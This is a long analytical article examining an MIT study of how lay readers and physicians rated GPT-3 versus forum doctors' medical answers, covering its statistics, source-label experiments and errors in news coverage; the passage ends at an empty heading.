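The MIT study's trust gap of 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Based on measurements by Witchel and colleagues, about four noticeable errors in each doctor's answer would be enough to produce it. The answer about taping has at least that many, including "iif", "gt" and "circulaiton", but the pacemaker answer has none. Nobody has published a count for all 30 doctors' answers. Spelling can explain why participants marked down certain answers, but probably not the whole gap.

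Witchel and colleagues also asked a separate group of 30 people how they had chosen their ratings. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, while only 20% said they had used prior knowledge of the subject. Readers who cannot check the medical content have little else to judge by, and LLMs rarely make spelling mistakes.

Patients have also preferred AI writing in a more formal setting. In *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries*, a 2025 survey, 47 people read two hospital discharge letters written by ChatGPT and two by an ear, nose and throat doctor. They found ChatGPT's letters significantly easier to read and rated their medical information higher, at 3.87 against 3.44. Two letters from each source are weak evidence about doctors' letters in general, but the result suggests that the preference is not limited to web forums.

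Clarity may not be the only reason participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers. They understood the low-accuracy AI answers almost as well as the high-accuracy ones (4.48 against 4.58), but the low-accuracy answers' lead over the doctors' answers in trust was only about half as large. Some participants may have noticed a difference in substance, but the evidence for this is thin because trust in the two groups of AI answers did not differ significantly.

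The comparison is limited in what it can show about doctors. Hedrih (2025) observes in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that the forum doctors were probably trying to be useful rather than to give the best answer they could.

### The participants and the setting

As in the study as a whole, few people in the second experiment were 50 or older. Of the 96 participants, 45 reported a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Shekar and colleagues add that people who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Such people might be more willing to trust fluent text, or quicker to notice its flaws, so it is hard to tell which way the sample skews the results.

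The study's timing matters especially for the guessing task. Participants did it before the preprint appeared in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, so none of them could have used ChatGPT for long. People who use chatbots every day may have learned to recognise their style, but that style has also changed, so a better or worse result today would not be surprising.

The participants were also only imagining the complaints they read about. Someone who has had headaches for four years knows which doctors they have seen and what those doctors ruled out, so they might immediately dismiss an answer that seems sensible to a stranger. The parent of a coughing baby might accept reassurance too readily, or not at all.

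Nor could participants respond to an answer, whereas a patient can ask a doctor or a chatbot what an abbreviation means.

Hiding the source removed information that forum readers normally have. HealthTap shows the doctor's name and specialty next to each reply, so a reader of the taping advice could see that a hand surgeon had written it. According to InformationWeek, HealthTap also sent each question to several physicians and let them mark whether they agreed with a colleague's answer. Participants in the MIT study saw only the text, including its spelling mistakes.

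## How participants judged the low-accuracy answers

The low-accuracy AI answers, on which the case for overtrust rests, also did well in the second experiment. Participants judged them valid 87% of the time. On all three main measures, the low-accuracy answers came out between the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers:

| What participants judged | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers | P-value, low-accuracy vs doctors' | P-value, low-accuracy vs high-accuracy |
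|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response is valid | 81% yes | 87% yes | 95% yes | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| The response is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The response is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

None of these six differences was statistically significant. Shekar and colleagues emphasise that participants rated the low-accuracy answers much like the doctors' answers. They could equally have said the same of the high-accuracy AI answers, since the average trust rating for the low-accuracy answers was almost exactly halfway between the other two.

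The identical P-values come from the correction for multiple comparisons. It multiplies the smallest of three P-values by three and the second smallest by two, then raises the largest to match the adjusted second if it would otherwise be lower. Without the correction, the P-value is about 0.06 for the difference in validity between low-accuracy and high-accuracy answers, and about 0.08 for one of the two differences in trust. Both are close to significance, and a somewhat larger study could easily have found significant differences.

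### Whether participants would act on the low-accuracy answers

The low-accuracy answers did not stand out on participants' intended next steps either:

| What participants would do | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers | P-value across all three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 0.094 |
| Search for additional information | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 0.10 |
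| Seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.56 | 0.26 |

Participants were generally inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice, rating this 3.85 on average, just short of "agree". They were just as inclined to look for more information, and many who would have followed an answer probably meant to check it first.

The question about following advice is also hard to interpret for some answers. GPT-3's reply about marijuana and the pacemaker recommended talking to a healthcare provider, so anyone who followed it would have seen a professional. GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery contained no advice, so a participant who agreed to "follow" it may have meant that they would have the operation, or only that they believed the sentence.

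### The argument from ratings to harm

Shekar and colleagues argue that lay readers cannot tell AI answers from doctors' answers, rate even the weaker AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and say they would act on them. Some of those answers contain inaccurate information, so people who rely on AI without a physician could follow bad advice. The researchers warn in the preprint that this could lead to misdiagnosis, wrong treatment and death.

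The researchers also argue that developers and doctors who test medical AI only for accuracy would miss a danger. Physicians who find an LLM's answers inaccurate will probably judge the model unfit for use, but lay users may be quite satisfied with it. This is a good argument, and it holds even if lay readers trust bad answers less than good ones, as long as their trust falls much less than the accuracy does.

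A heading in the preprint's discussion calls the low-accuracy answers "equally valid" and "more trustworthy" in comparison with doctors' answers. The tests support neither description, because the difference was not significant.

### What an equivalence test would add

An **equivalence test** can show that any difference is too small to matter, which an ordinary significance test cannot do, as Halsey explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025). In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give the example of two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (P = 0.28). If a difference of up to 3 beats per minute is unimportant, the result is inconclusive because the data cannot rule out a larger one. It would therefore be careless to report that heart rate was the same in both groups.

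To run the test, researchers first choose the largest difference, in either direction, that they would regard as negligible. They then run one test to see whether the data rule out a difference above the upper limit, and another for a difference below the lower limit. If both tests succeed, the two averages are equivalent for practical purposes. Researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, lies entirely between the two limits.

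The MIT researchers did not report such a test, but their P-values allow a rough version for trust in the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers. The standard error below is the uncertainty in the difference:

difference = 4.06 − 3.85 = 0.21

standard error ≈ 0.12

90% confidence interval ≈ 0.21 ± 1.66 × 0.12, or roughly 0 to 0.4

If 0.3 points is the largest negligible difference, the interval extends past that limit and the result is what Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls undetermined, meaning that it demonstrates neither a difference nor equivalence. With a limit of 0.5 points, the two types of answer would count as equivalent, but that limit would be hard to defend because the researchers treat the high-accuracy answers' 0.41-point lead over the doctors' answers as important. Tomek and colleagues advise authors to state their limits prominently and justify them. Nobody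 knows how many points on a trust scale separate a reader who takes a drug from one who doesn't, so any limit for this study would be partly a guess.

The study was also too small for a strict test of equivalence. Ratings of the same answer tend to agree, so the roughly 320 ratings of each type of answer carried about as much information as 160 independent ones, judging by the standard error. Lakens calculates that if there is no true difference, researchers need 191 independent observations per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 standard deviations, and 429 for equivalence within 0.2.

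However, the argument about overtrust requires only that participants did not trust the low-accuracy answers noticeably less than the doctors' answers, rather than full equivalence. A one-sided test can address this. If participants trusted the low-accuracy answers more, that would strengthen the argument. Since the interval starts at about zero, the data make it unlikely that participants trusted the low-accuracy answers meaningfully less. This conclusion is firmer than any the researchers' own tests support about the comparison.

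### Whether participants noticed the difference in quality

The doctors' answers are difficult to use as a benchmark because they were often hard to read. It is better to compare the two groups of AI answers with each other, since the same model wrote both in much the same style.

Participants probably noticed a small difference in quality. They rated the high-accuracy answers better on validity, trust and completeness. They were also slightly more willing to follow them, and slightly less inclined to look for more information or seek medical attention afterwards. The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who distrusts an answer will tend to rate it lower on the other measures too.

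The third experiment, in which participants saw a source label, offers some confirmation. Shekar and colleagues used their tests there to compare the labels, not the types of answer, but a simple average across the three labels gives a similar ranking of the AI answers:

| What participants judged | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 83% yes | 88% yes | 95% yes |
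| Trustworthy | 3.92 | 4.01 | 4.25 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.66 | 3.65 | 4.03 |

In the second experiment, the gap between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers was at least as large as in the earlier one for both trust and completeness, so it probably wasn't due to who took part. It could still be due to which questions ended up in each group, because both experiments used the same answers. The low-accuracy answers' lead over the doctors' answers shrank for trust and disappeared for completeness, which is a good reason not to claim that people trust low-accuracy AI answers more than doctors.

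The 0.20-point difference in trust in the second experiment is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly drawn trust rating for a high-accuracy answer would be higher than one for a low-accuracy answer only about 56% of the time. A reader who relied on trust to filter out GPT-3's low-accuracy answers would accept most of them.

Researchers who study misinformation call this ability to tell good from bad **discernment**. According to the review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a test of discernment needs a balanced set of true and false claims, because people who accept every false claim may accept everything. A basic score is the percentage of good items people accept minus the percentage of bad items they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 100. The MIT participants' score for validity was 95 − 87 = 8.

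Participants in another study did far better. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice on five common health problems. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate piece was accurate and 23% said the same of an inaccurate one, which gives a score of just over 50. They also trusted inaccurate advice less, by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

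Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study probably had an easier task, because they could compare three replies about each health problem and one inaccurate reply said that heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. Even so, 36% of participants accepted a reply that blamed a headache with visual disturbance on probable eye strain or dehydration. Lay readers can apparently reject a crude error fairly often, but many accept a plausible one. However, Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate themselves, without a clinician.

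The low score in the MIT study may partly reflect the material. Most of the low-accuracy answers were medium ones, and readers could reasonably accept many of those. Suppose that six of the 30, or 20%, were poor, the most likely number in a random draw. Suppose also that participants rejected the medium answers only as often as the high-accuracy ones, 5% of the time. To reach the overall rejection rate of 13%, they must have rejected the poor answers at a much higher rate, *x*:

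0.13 = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × *x*, so *x* = 0.45

On these assumptions, participants rejected almost half of the poor answers, which would be respectable for people without medical training. But the published averages also fit the possibility that they rejected 13% of both poor and medium answers, which would mean they hardly noticed which answers were worst. A breakdown of the ratings by the physicians' scores would show which possibility is closer to the truth, and it matters more for assessing harm than the comparison with doctors does.

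### Whether the advice was harmful

The researchers call the advice "potentially harmful" and write in the preprint's abstract that it led participants to seek "unnecessary medical attention". Both phrases go beyond what they measured, because the physicians did not grade harm or whether the person asking needed to see a doctor.

The claim about unnecessary care is the weaker of the two. Ratings for seeking medical attention did not differ significantly between the types of answer, and a patient may need to see a doctor anyway. Someone with four years of headaches after a brain injury, for example, probably should. A poor answer that worries a reader into making an appointment does less harm than one that wrongly reassures them. Participants also had to imagine that they were already asking their doctor, so some may have taken "seek medical attention" to mean a follow-up appointment.

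The claim about harmful advice is more plausible, since some of the answers contained errors and participants were inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers as a group. The harm would depend on which answers they followed, how serious the errors were and what they would have done otherwise. A mistake about a baby's breathing could be fatal, for example, while one about taping a football player's fingers might only cause some discomfort.

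The researchers could better assess the risk of harm with the grades they already have. An inaccurate answer that gives one firm instruction is more dangerous than one full of qualifications, and the strength grades could separate the two. In the preprint, they report strength for the AI answers as a whole, but not for the low-accuracy group. If participants were as willing to follow the firm, inaccurate answers as the rest, the concern about harm would be much better founded. Injuries do occur, but evidence for them has to come from other sources.

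### A defensible version of the finding

The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Lay readers who did not know the source trusted GPT-3's weaker answers nearly as much as its better ones, and no less than short replies from doctors on a forum. They also said they would tend to follow the weaker answers. Their trust varied too little with quality, as judged by physicians, to reliably protect them from a weak answer.

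This version of the claim can be true even if the weaker answers were not false and readers noticed something wrong with them. It does not establish that people trust AI too much, because participants in the second experiment had no reason to think that a machine had written anything they read. They may have overtrusted clear medical writing in general. The claim also depends on the physicians' unblinded grades. If the physicians graded too strictly, some of the apparent overtrust was participants correctly rating answers higher than the physicians did.

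### A study that could establish overtrust

A better study would show some readers a correct answer to a question and other readers an incorrect one. The two answers should match in length and style so that only the medical content differs. Clinicians who don't know the source of the answers should check both against guidelines and grade how much each could harm a patient who followed it.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied a similar question in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. They showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in a pair reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in the guidelines and the other recommended a treatment that is common in India but goes against them, such as antibiotics for the cold. Most participants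 preferred the chatbot that went against the guidelines. For another 100 people, the researchers added a sentence to the guideline-based advice explaining why the familiar treatment was unsuitable, and preferences shifted towards the guideline-based advice.

Those participants seem to have accepted poor advice largely because it resembled the care they were used to. This problem differs from overtrust in AI and calls for a different remedy, so a study also needs to vary the apparent source while keeping the text the same. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) did this with 405 people, who read two true and two false health texts presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. People generally rated the true texts as more credible. But false texts gained credibility when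 they appeared as a ChatGPT reply or a forum post, so the effect was not specific to AI. The study used only four texts, and the true and false ones covered different topics, so the result may not carry over to other health claims.

Studies should also measure people's decisions instead of their ratings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help. When a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. In the other 35.4% of these cases, the advice led the physician to switch to a wrong answer, so this rate directly measures overreliance. The same method would work with lay readers, who could say what they would do about a medical complaint before and after reading the advice.

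Studies of trust need to control explanations and citations as well as style. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an LLM's help. They relied more on both right and wrong answers when the LLM gave an explanation, but less on wrong answers when it gave sources. The physicians, however, resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one. If a study doesn't control which answers include citations, they could raise or lower the overtrust it measures, regardless of how accurate the advice is.

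The researchers should decide in advance what difference in trust would be too small to matter, and they should use many more questions. Most of the uncertainty in the MIT study's trust comparison appears to come from differences between individual answers, so writing new answers would help more than recruiting another few hundred participants to read the same 90.

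## Ratings when participants were told a source

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 new participants at the start of the survey who had written the answers. Each participant saw one randomly chosen source label ("doctor", "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI") for all ten answers, although the answers were still a mix of forum doctors' replies, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

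Many of the labels were therefore false. "Doctor assisted by AI" was always wrong, because GPT-3 and the forum doctors had worked separately. If the three types of answer came up equally often, "doctor" was wrong for two thirds of the answers shown under it and "AI" for one third, so about two in three answers overall had a false label.

About a third of the participants, roughly 33 people, saw each label. Each combination of label and type of answer received roughly 110 ratings, so the results are less precise than those of the second experiment.

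### Trust under each label

The average trust ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Type of answer | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" | P-value across the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.022 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.0042 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |

Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more when they believed a doctor had written them. The difference was 0.45 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the gap between these answers and the doctors' answers when the source was hidden. For the doctors' answers, trust differed significantly only between the labels "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" (P = 0.021), not between "doctor" and "AI" (P = 0.20).

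The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. Shekar and colleagues interpret this as a synergy, in which a doctor's name raises trust only when the answer is also good, but their analysis can't establish that. They tested the labels separately for each type of answer, and an effect of the same size can be significant in one test but not in another. To show a synergy, they would have to test whether the label's effect differed between the types, and the preprint reports no such test.

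The labels made little difference to the other ratings. Participants answered eight questions about each pair, which gives 24 tests across the three types of answer. Only the two trust results shown above were significant, and about one significant result would be expected by chance. The researchers corrected for comparing several labels, but not for asking several questions. The result for the high-accuracy answers is strong enough to take seriously, especially since larger studies have also found that people trust advice more when it is labelled as coming from a human, but the result for the doctors' answers is less reliable.

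The size of the effect is uncertain too. Participants who saw the "doctor" label also said they understood the *questions* behind the high-accuracy answers better than those who saw "AI" (4.18 versus 3.77). A label about the answers should hardly affect that, and the difference was not significant. But it is almost as large as the difference in trust, which illustrates how much two groups of about 33 people can differ by chance.

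The questionnaire may also have weakened the labels' effect. As in the second experiment, participants were told to imagine asking their doctor when they answered the questions about next steps. This contradicted the label for those who had just read that an AI wrote the answers, and some may have ignored either the label or the instruction.

### Answers with true labels

Outside an experiment, a reader who knows the source usually knows the true one. The closest match in the MIT data is between doctors' answers labelled "doctor" and AI answers labelled "AI":

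| What participants judged | Doctors' answers, labelled "doctor" | High-accuracy AI answers, labelled "AI" | Low-accuracy AI answers, labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the response | 4.16 | 4.37 | 4.27 |
| The response is valid | 86% yes | 95% yes | 88% yes |
| The response is trustworthy | 4.15 | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| The response is complete and satisfactory | 3.73 | 3.96 | 3.65 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.69 |

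When the sources were correctly labeled, the high-accuracy AI answers scored 4.10 for trust and the doctors' answers 4.15. With the source hidden, the AI answers had led by 0.41 points. This comparison is based on the published averages, not on a test in the paper. Different people gave the two ratings, and the spread between groups in this experiment suggests a margin of error of at least 0.3 points either way, so the data are compatible with a modest lead for either side.

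With GPT-3's weaker answers included in their original proportion, the AI answers had an average trust rating of about 4.03, about 0.12 points lower than the doctors' answers. When the source was hidden, GPT-3's average, calculated the same way, was 0.32 points higher than the doctors'.

The low-accuracy column is most relevant to the claim in the paper's title, because participants who saw the "AI" label believed they were reading AI advice, unlike those in the second experiment. They still rated their trust in the low-accuracy answers at 3.93 and called 88% of them valid. This is the study's most direct evidence of overtrust in AI, and it comes from about 33 people. The result is also less striking than the headline finding, since these participants trusted the low-accuracy answers somewhat less than others trusted correctly labeled doctors' answers.

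### Preferring a text and trusting a source

People can prefer what an AI writes and still trust doctors more. The averages for the high-accuracy answers show both tendencies at once. Starting from a doctor's answer with a true label, one can first swap the text and then the label:

doctor's text, labelled "doctor": 4.15

AI text, labelled "doctor": 4.55 (0.40 higher)

AI text, labelled "AI": 4.10 (0.45 lower)

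Participants' lower trust in the AI label roughly offset their preference for the high-accuracy AI text. They rated that text above the doctors' text under all three labels, and they rated all three types of text higher when labeled "doctor" than when labeled "AI", although several of these differences were small.

These results are consistent with each other because the word "doctor" gives lay readers information they can't get from the text. It implies years of training, a licence that can be lost, and someone who is supposed to act in the patient's interest. Persuasion researchers likewise distinguish a source's credibility, which depends on its perceived competence and good intentions, from features of the message.

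In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested how the source and the message affected 1,502 US adults' ratings of health advice. Advice attributed to a human nurse averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an "AI nurse". Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against them scored 3.12, so the message mattered about as much as the source.

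*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of text and label most cleanly. Its 142 participants read answers by health professionals or GPT-4, some labelled as human and some as AI, regardless of who had written them. They trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' (3.97 against 3.89), and answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI (4.04 against 3.82). As in the MIT study, they gave AI answers labelled as human the highest ratings (4.07). When the labels were accurate, they trusted the professionals' answers more than GPT-4's (4.01 against 3.87).

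The preference for AI text was much weaker there than in the MIT study, probably in part because the professionals had written reference material rather than hurried forum replies with a 400-character limit. How much people prefer AI text probably depends heavily on the human writing it is compared with. The effect of the label may be more stable, but nine in ten of Sun and colleagues' participants were under 35, so their results provide little evidence about older patients.

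The MIT participants seemed to reward doctors more than they penalised AI, though this is less clear. Compared with participants in the second experiment, who were not told the source, they trusted both the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers about 0.3 points more when the label was "doctor". When the label was "AI", they trusted the doctors' answers about the same and the high-accuracy AI answers 0.16 points less. However, the two experiments had different participants, and the researchers did not test this comparison.

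### Why "doctor assisted by AI" brought no gain

Averaged over the three types of answer, trust was 4.26 for answers labeled "doctor", 3.97 for "AI" and 3.95 for "doctor assisted by AI". Adding AI to the doctor label appears to have lowered trust about as much as replacing the doctor with AI. Shekar and colleagues had thought the ideal might be to combine the trust people place in a physician with the thorough, readable answers of an AI, but participants trusted answers labeled as a combination no more than those labeled "AI".

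One reason may be that any mention of AI makes a doctor less appealing. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), US adults trusted a fictitious family doctor less if an advertisement mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administration. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may take a mention of AI as a sign that the doctor is outsourcing clinical judgment.

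The label "Doctor assisted by AI" was also vague. It could describe a specialist who uses software to check a dose, or someone who pastes a chatbot's reply into a forum. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kind of assistance matters to patients. Members of the German public who imagined visits to an eye doctor trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in the images (5.00 against 5.37 out of 7). In a follow-up experiment, that gap appeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output and the images together, but not when the doctor formed an opinion first. Participants in the MIT study weren't told which kind of assistance was meant, and many may have assumed a kind they trusted less.

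Describing the doctor's role more clearly can increase trust. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) showed 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel simulated results from an app that assesses moles in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*. Trust averaged 76.9 out of 100 when a dermatologist supervised the AI and 65.7 when the AI worked alone. Participants were also more inclined to follow the supervised advice.

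The Dutch result conflicts with the MIT result less than it seems to. Each Dutch participant saw both versions, which makes the dermatologist's contribution hard to overlook, while each MIT participant saw only one label. The Dutch app also presented the doctor as a check on the AI, whereas the MIT label presented the AI as a helper to the doctor. Finally, the MIT experiment had so few people per label that it could easily have missed a small benefit.

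### The recommendations

Shekar and colleagues recommend in the preprint that a physician at least stay involved to filter out inaccurate information and inappropriate advice. They also want healthcare providers to explain the physician's role to patients, and call for standard ways to evaluate how well doctors and AI work together.

Having a physician check an answer helps catch mistakes whether or not patients find the arrangement reassuring, so the disappointing result for "doctor assisted by AI" is not an argument against oversight. The experiment could not measure that benefit, because no physician had corrected any of the answers. Participants were reacting to the label, since the text was the same under all of them.

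The physicians who graded GPT-3's answers were stricter when they knew the source, so reviewers checking a draft for mistakes should probably be told if it comes from an AI. Shekar and colleagues also worry that a physician biased against AI might reject good answers.

Honesty is a good reason to disclose that advice comes from AI, but the MIT data give little reason to expect disclosure to protect readers from bad advice. To do that, it would have to lower trust in weak answers more than in good ones, and the reverse seems to have happened. Trust in high-accuracy AI answers was 0.45 points lower under the "AI" label than under "doctor", while trust in low-accuracy ones was only 0.16 points lower. The gap in trust between good and weak AI answers was 0.46 points under "doctor", 0.17 under "AI" and 0.09 under "doctor assisted by AI". The groups were small, so this pattern may be due to chance,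 but it is plausible because a label that covers every answer doesn't help readers pick out the wrong ones.

A company could gain trust by putting a doctor's name on AI text that no doctor had read, since the highest trust rating in the experiment, 4.55, went to AI answers that participants believed a doctor had written. Doctors who are open about using AI risk looking less competent than colleagues who keep quiet about it. A rule that requires everyone to disclose AI use would reduce that disadvantage. If the rule also required doctors to state what they did, such as reading and correcting the answer before the patient saw it, patients could judge how much to trust the answer better than they could from the label in the MIT study.

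## How the news reported the study

News reports simplified these mixed results to the claim that people trust AI's medical advice more than doctors', even when it is wrong. ZDNET put that claim in a headline in August 2025, and the story returned in January 2026. Journalists introduced some of the errors in the coverage, but others began in the abstract of Shekar and colleagues' paper.

### The order of the reports

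*Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025) is the earliest known detailed report and the most thorough. The technology news site ZDNET published it on 18 August 2025, three months after the paper came out. ZDNET described where the questions came from, how doctors had graded the AI answers and what each of the three experiments involved. It named GPT-3 as the model and called it "older".

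ZDNET discussed the study in the context of the shortage of doctors in the United States. It cited an essay by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who wrote that many large hospitals in Massachusetts were turning away new patients and that many people were already asking AI for medical advice. Kohane argued for comparing the health of patients who use AI with the health of patients under the current system, which is short of primary care doctors. The MIT study can't provide that comparison because it measured opinions of written answers, not health. But Kohane's point usefully corrects the headline, since a person who can't get an appointment isn't choosing AI over a doctor.

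On 10 October 2025, the psychology news site PsyPost published an article by Hedrih. On 3 November, Digital Health Insights published an unsigned article, *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025).

The story resurfaced in January 2026. NewsBytes, an Indian news site, covered it on 25 January. Two days later a blogger wrote in *The AI Will See You Now* (2026) that a recent New York Post article had "touched upon" the study. If that description is right, the Post's article had a broader subject and used the study as one piece of evidence.

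The study received modest coverage. All of these reports are in English, and the Indian one is the only sign that the story spread beyond the American press, so there is no basis for calling the coverage worldwide. Copies in search results can also make the coverage look larger than it is. For example, JikGuard, a company that sells anti-cheating software for games, reposted ZDNET's whole article on its website without adding any reporting.

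### How far the later reports repeat the earlier ones

The Digital Health Insights headline closely resembles ZDNET's. Both contain the phrase "even when it's wrong", and both call the participants "patients", although they were members of the public who only imagined having the complaints. The writer may well have seen the ZDNET article, but must also have used another source, because Digital Health Insights gave the correct journal and month of publication and ZDNET got both wrong.

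Hedrih's article lists all six medical domains and all eight things participants rated. Neither the abstract nor ZDNET's report gives either list in full, so Hedrih seems to have worked from the paper itself. But the article's account of the findings follows the abstract almost sentence by sentence.

The blogger's summary of the New York Post article also traces back to the abstract. According to *The AI Will See You Now*, people rated the AI answers as more "accurate, valid, trustworthy, and complete". The last three adjectives appear in the same order in the abstract, which MIT Media Lab reprints on its project page, and "accurate" probably comes from a later sentence there. The blogger adds that these answers included advice that could lead to unnecessary or harmful medical actions, which is also in the abstract. The Post may have taken all this directly from the abstract or from an earlier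 report such as Hedrih's.

### The claims compared with the study

Some of the claims below appeared in print, and others are misunderstandings a reader could easily get from the abstract or the timing of the coverage.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What the study did or found |
|---|---|---|
| The paper appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine | ZDNET | It appeared in NEJM AI |
| The study is recent | The timing of the January 2026 coverage | The researchers submitted it in June 2023, and NEJM AI published it in May 2025 |
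| ChatGPT wrote the AI answers | An easy guess from the abstract, which mentions only "a large language model" | GPT-3 wrote them, using a model older than ChatGPT |
| The 300 participants included experts | An easy guess from the abstract, which mentions experts but not how many or what they did | Ten physicians graded answers separately |
| All 300 rated the answers without knowing the source | Digital Health Insights | 96 did so; 98 guessed the source and 100 saw a source label |
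| Experts rated AI answers higher than doctors' | The abstract, Hedrih and Digital Health Insights | No significant difference with the source hidden, and lower grades for AI with the source known |
| Even doctors can't tell AI answers from human ones | ZDNET | The physicians graded the answers; the study reports no guesses from them about the source |
| People trust AI over doctors | ZDNET and Digital Health Insights | True of the high-accuracy AI answers with the source hidden, but not when the labels were correct |
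| This held even when the AI was wrong | ZDNET and Digital Health Insights | Trust in low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from trust in doctors' answers, and many of those AI answers were not clearly wrong |

The wrong journal is the easiest of these errors to spot. It doesn't change the findings but makes them seem more authoritative, and ZDNET called the New England Journal of Medicine "prestigious". Kohane's essay did appear there, so ZDNET may have confused the essay's journal with the study's. ZDNET also dated the paper to June 2025 instead of May, possibly because it used the date of a monthly issue.

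The claim that people trust AI over doctors is more misleading because it merges two findings that point in different directions. Participants who didn't know the source preferred GPT-3's better answers, but those who saw a source label trusted the same text more when they believed a doctor had written it. A headline about trusting "AI over doctors" suggests that people knowingly chose AI. ZDNET did report the effect of the doctor label further down in its article.

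### The mistake about experts in the abstract

Shekar and colleagues write in the published abstract that "both experts and nonexperts exhibited bias" and found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors'. This makes four claims, one for each combination of group and quality, and the results support only one of them:

| Who | More thorough? | More accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (physician raters) | No. The AI answers' average for completeness was slightly lower with the source hidden and clearly lower with it known | No. The same pattern held for accuracy |
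| Nonexperts (lay participants) | Yes for the high-accuracy answers with the source hidden, but not significantly for the low-accuracy ones | Nobody asked them. They judged whether answers were "valid", and again only the high-accuracy answers did significantly better |

The abstract's statement is close to the opposite of the result for the physicians, whose bias, if it was one, was against AI.

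The mistake is harder to notice because the same abstract also states that experts rated AI answers "significantly higher when the source of the response was unknown". This is correct, but it compares AI answers whose source was hidden with AI answers whose source was known. Readers who have just been told that experts preferred AI answers will probably think the experts preferred them even more strongly when they didn't know the source. But hiding the source only raised the ratings of AI answers to roughly the level of the doctors' answers.

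The error may have come from condensing the paper. Its results contain two kinds of bias: lay readers preferred AI text, and physicians gave lower grades to answers they knew came from AI. An author trying to fit both into one sentence could have accidentally attributed the same preference to both groups. This is a guess, but it would explain why the sentence begins with the word "bias" and ends by saying that both groups still valued a doctor's involvement. The statement was in the preprint's abstract in August 2024 and was still there when NEJM AI published the paper nine months later.

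Because of this sentence, how accurately journalists reported the findings on experts depended mostly on which part of the paper they used. ZDNET quoted from the results and correctly reported that doctors gave AI answers lower accuracy grades when they knew the source and similar grades when they didn't. Hedrih and Digital Health Insights relied on the abstract and repeated its mistake. Journalists have limited time and can reasonably expect an abstract to match the paper, so the authors and the journal bear most of the responsibility for this error.

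ZDNET made a different mistake about the experts, concluding that "even doctors can be fooled" and can't tell AI from a human. A physician could recognise a machine's style and still find the medical content accurate, so similar grades don't show that the physicians failed to notice the source. ZDNET's reading does have some indirect support. If physicians mark down answers they know to be from AI, and the blinded physicians did not mark them down, perhaps they didn't recognise them. But that reasoning holds only if bias caused the lower grades, and the two panels differed in other ways. Only a guessing task like the one the lay participants did could settle the question.

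### Wording that grew stronger

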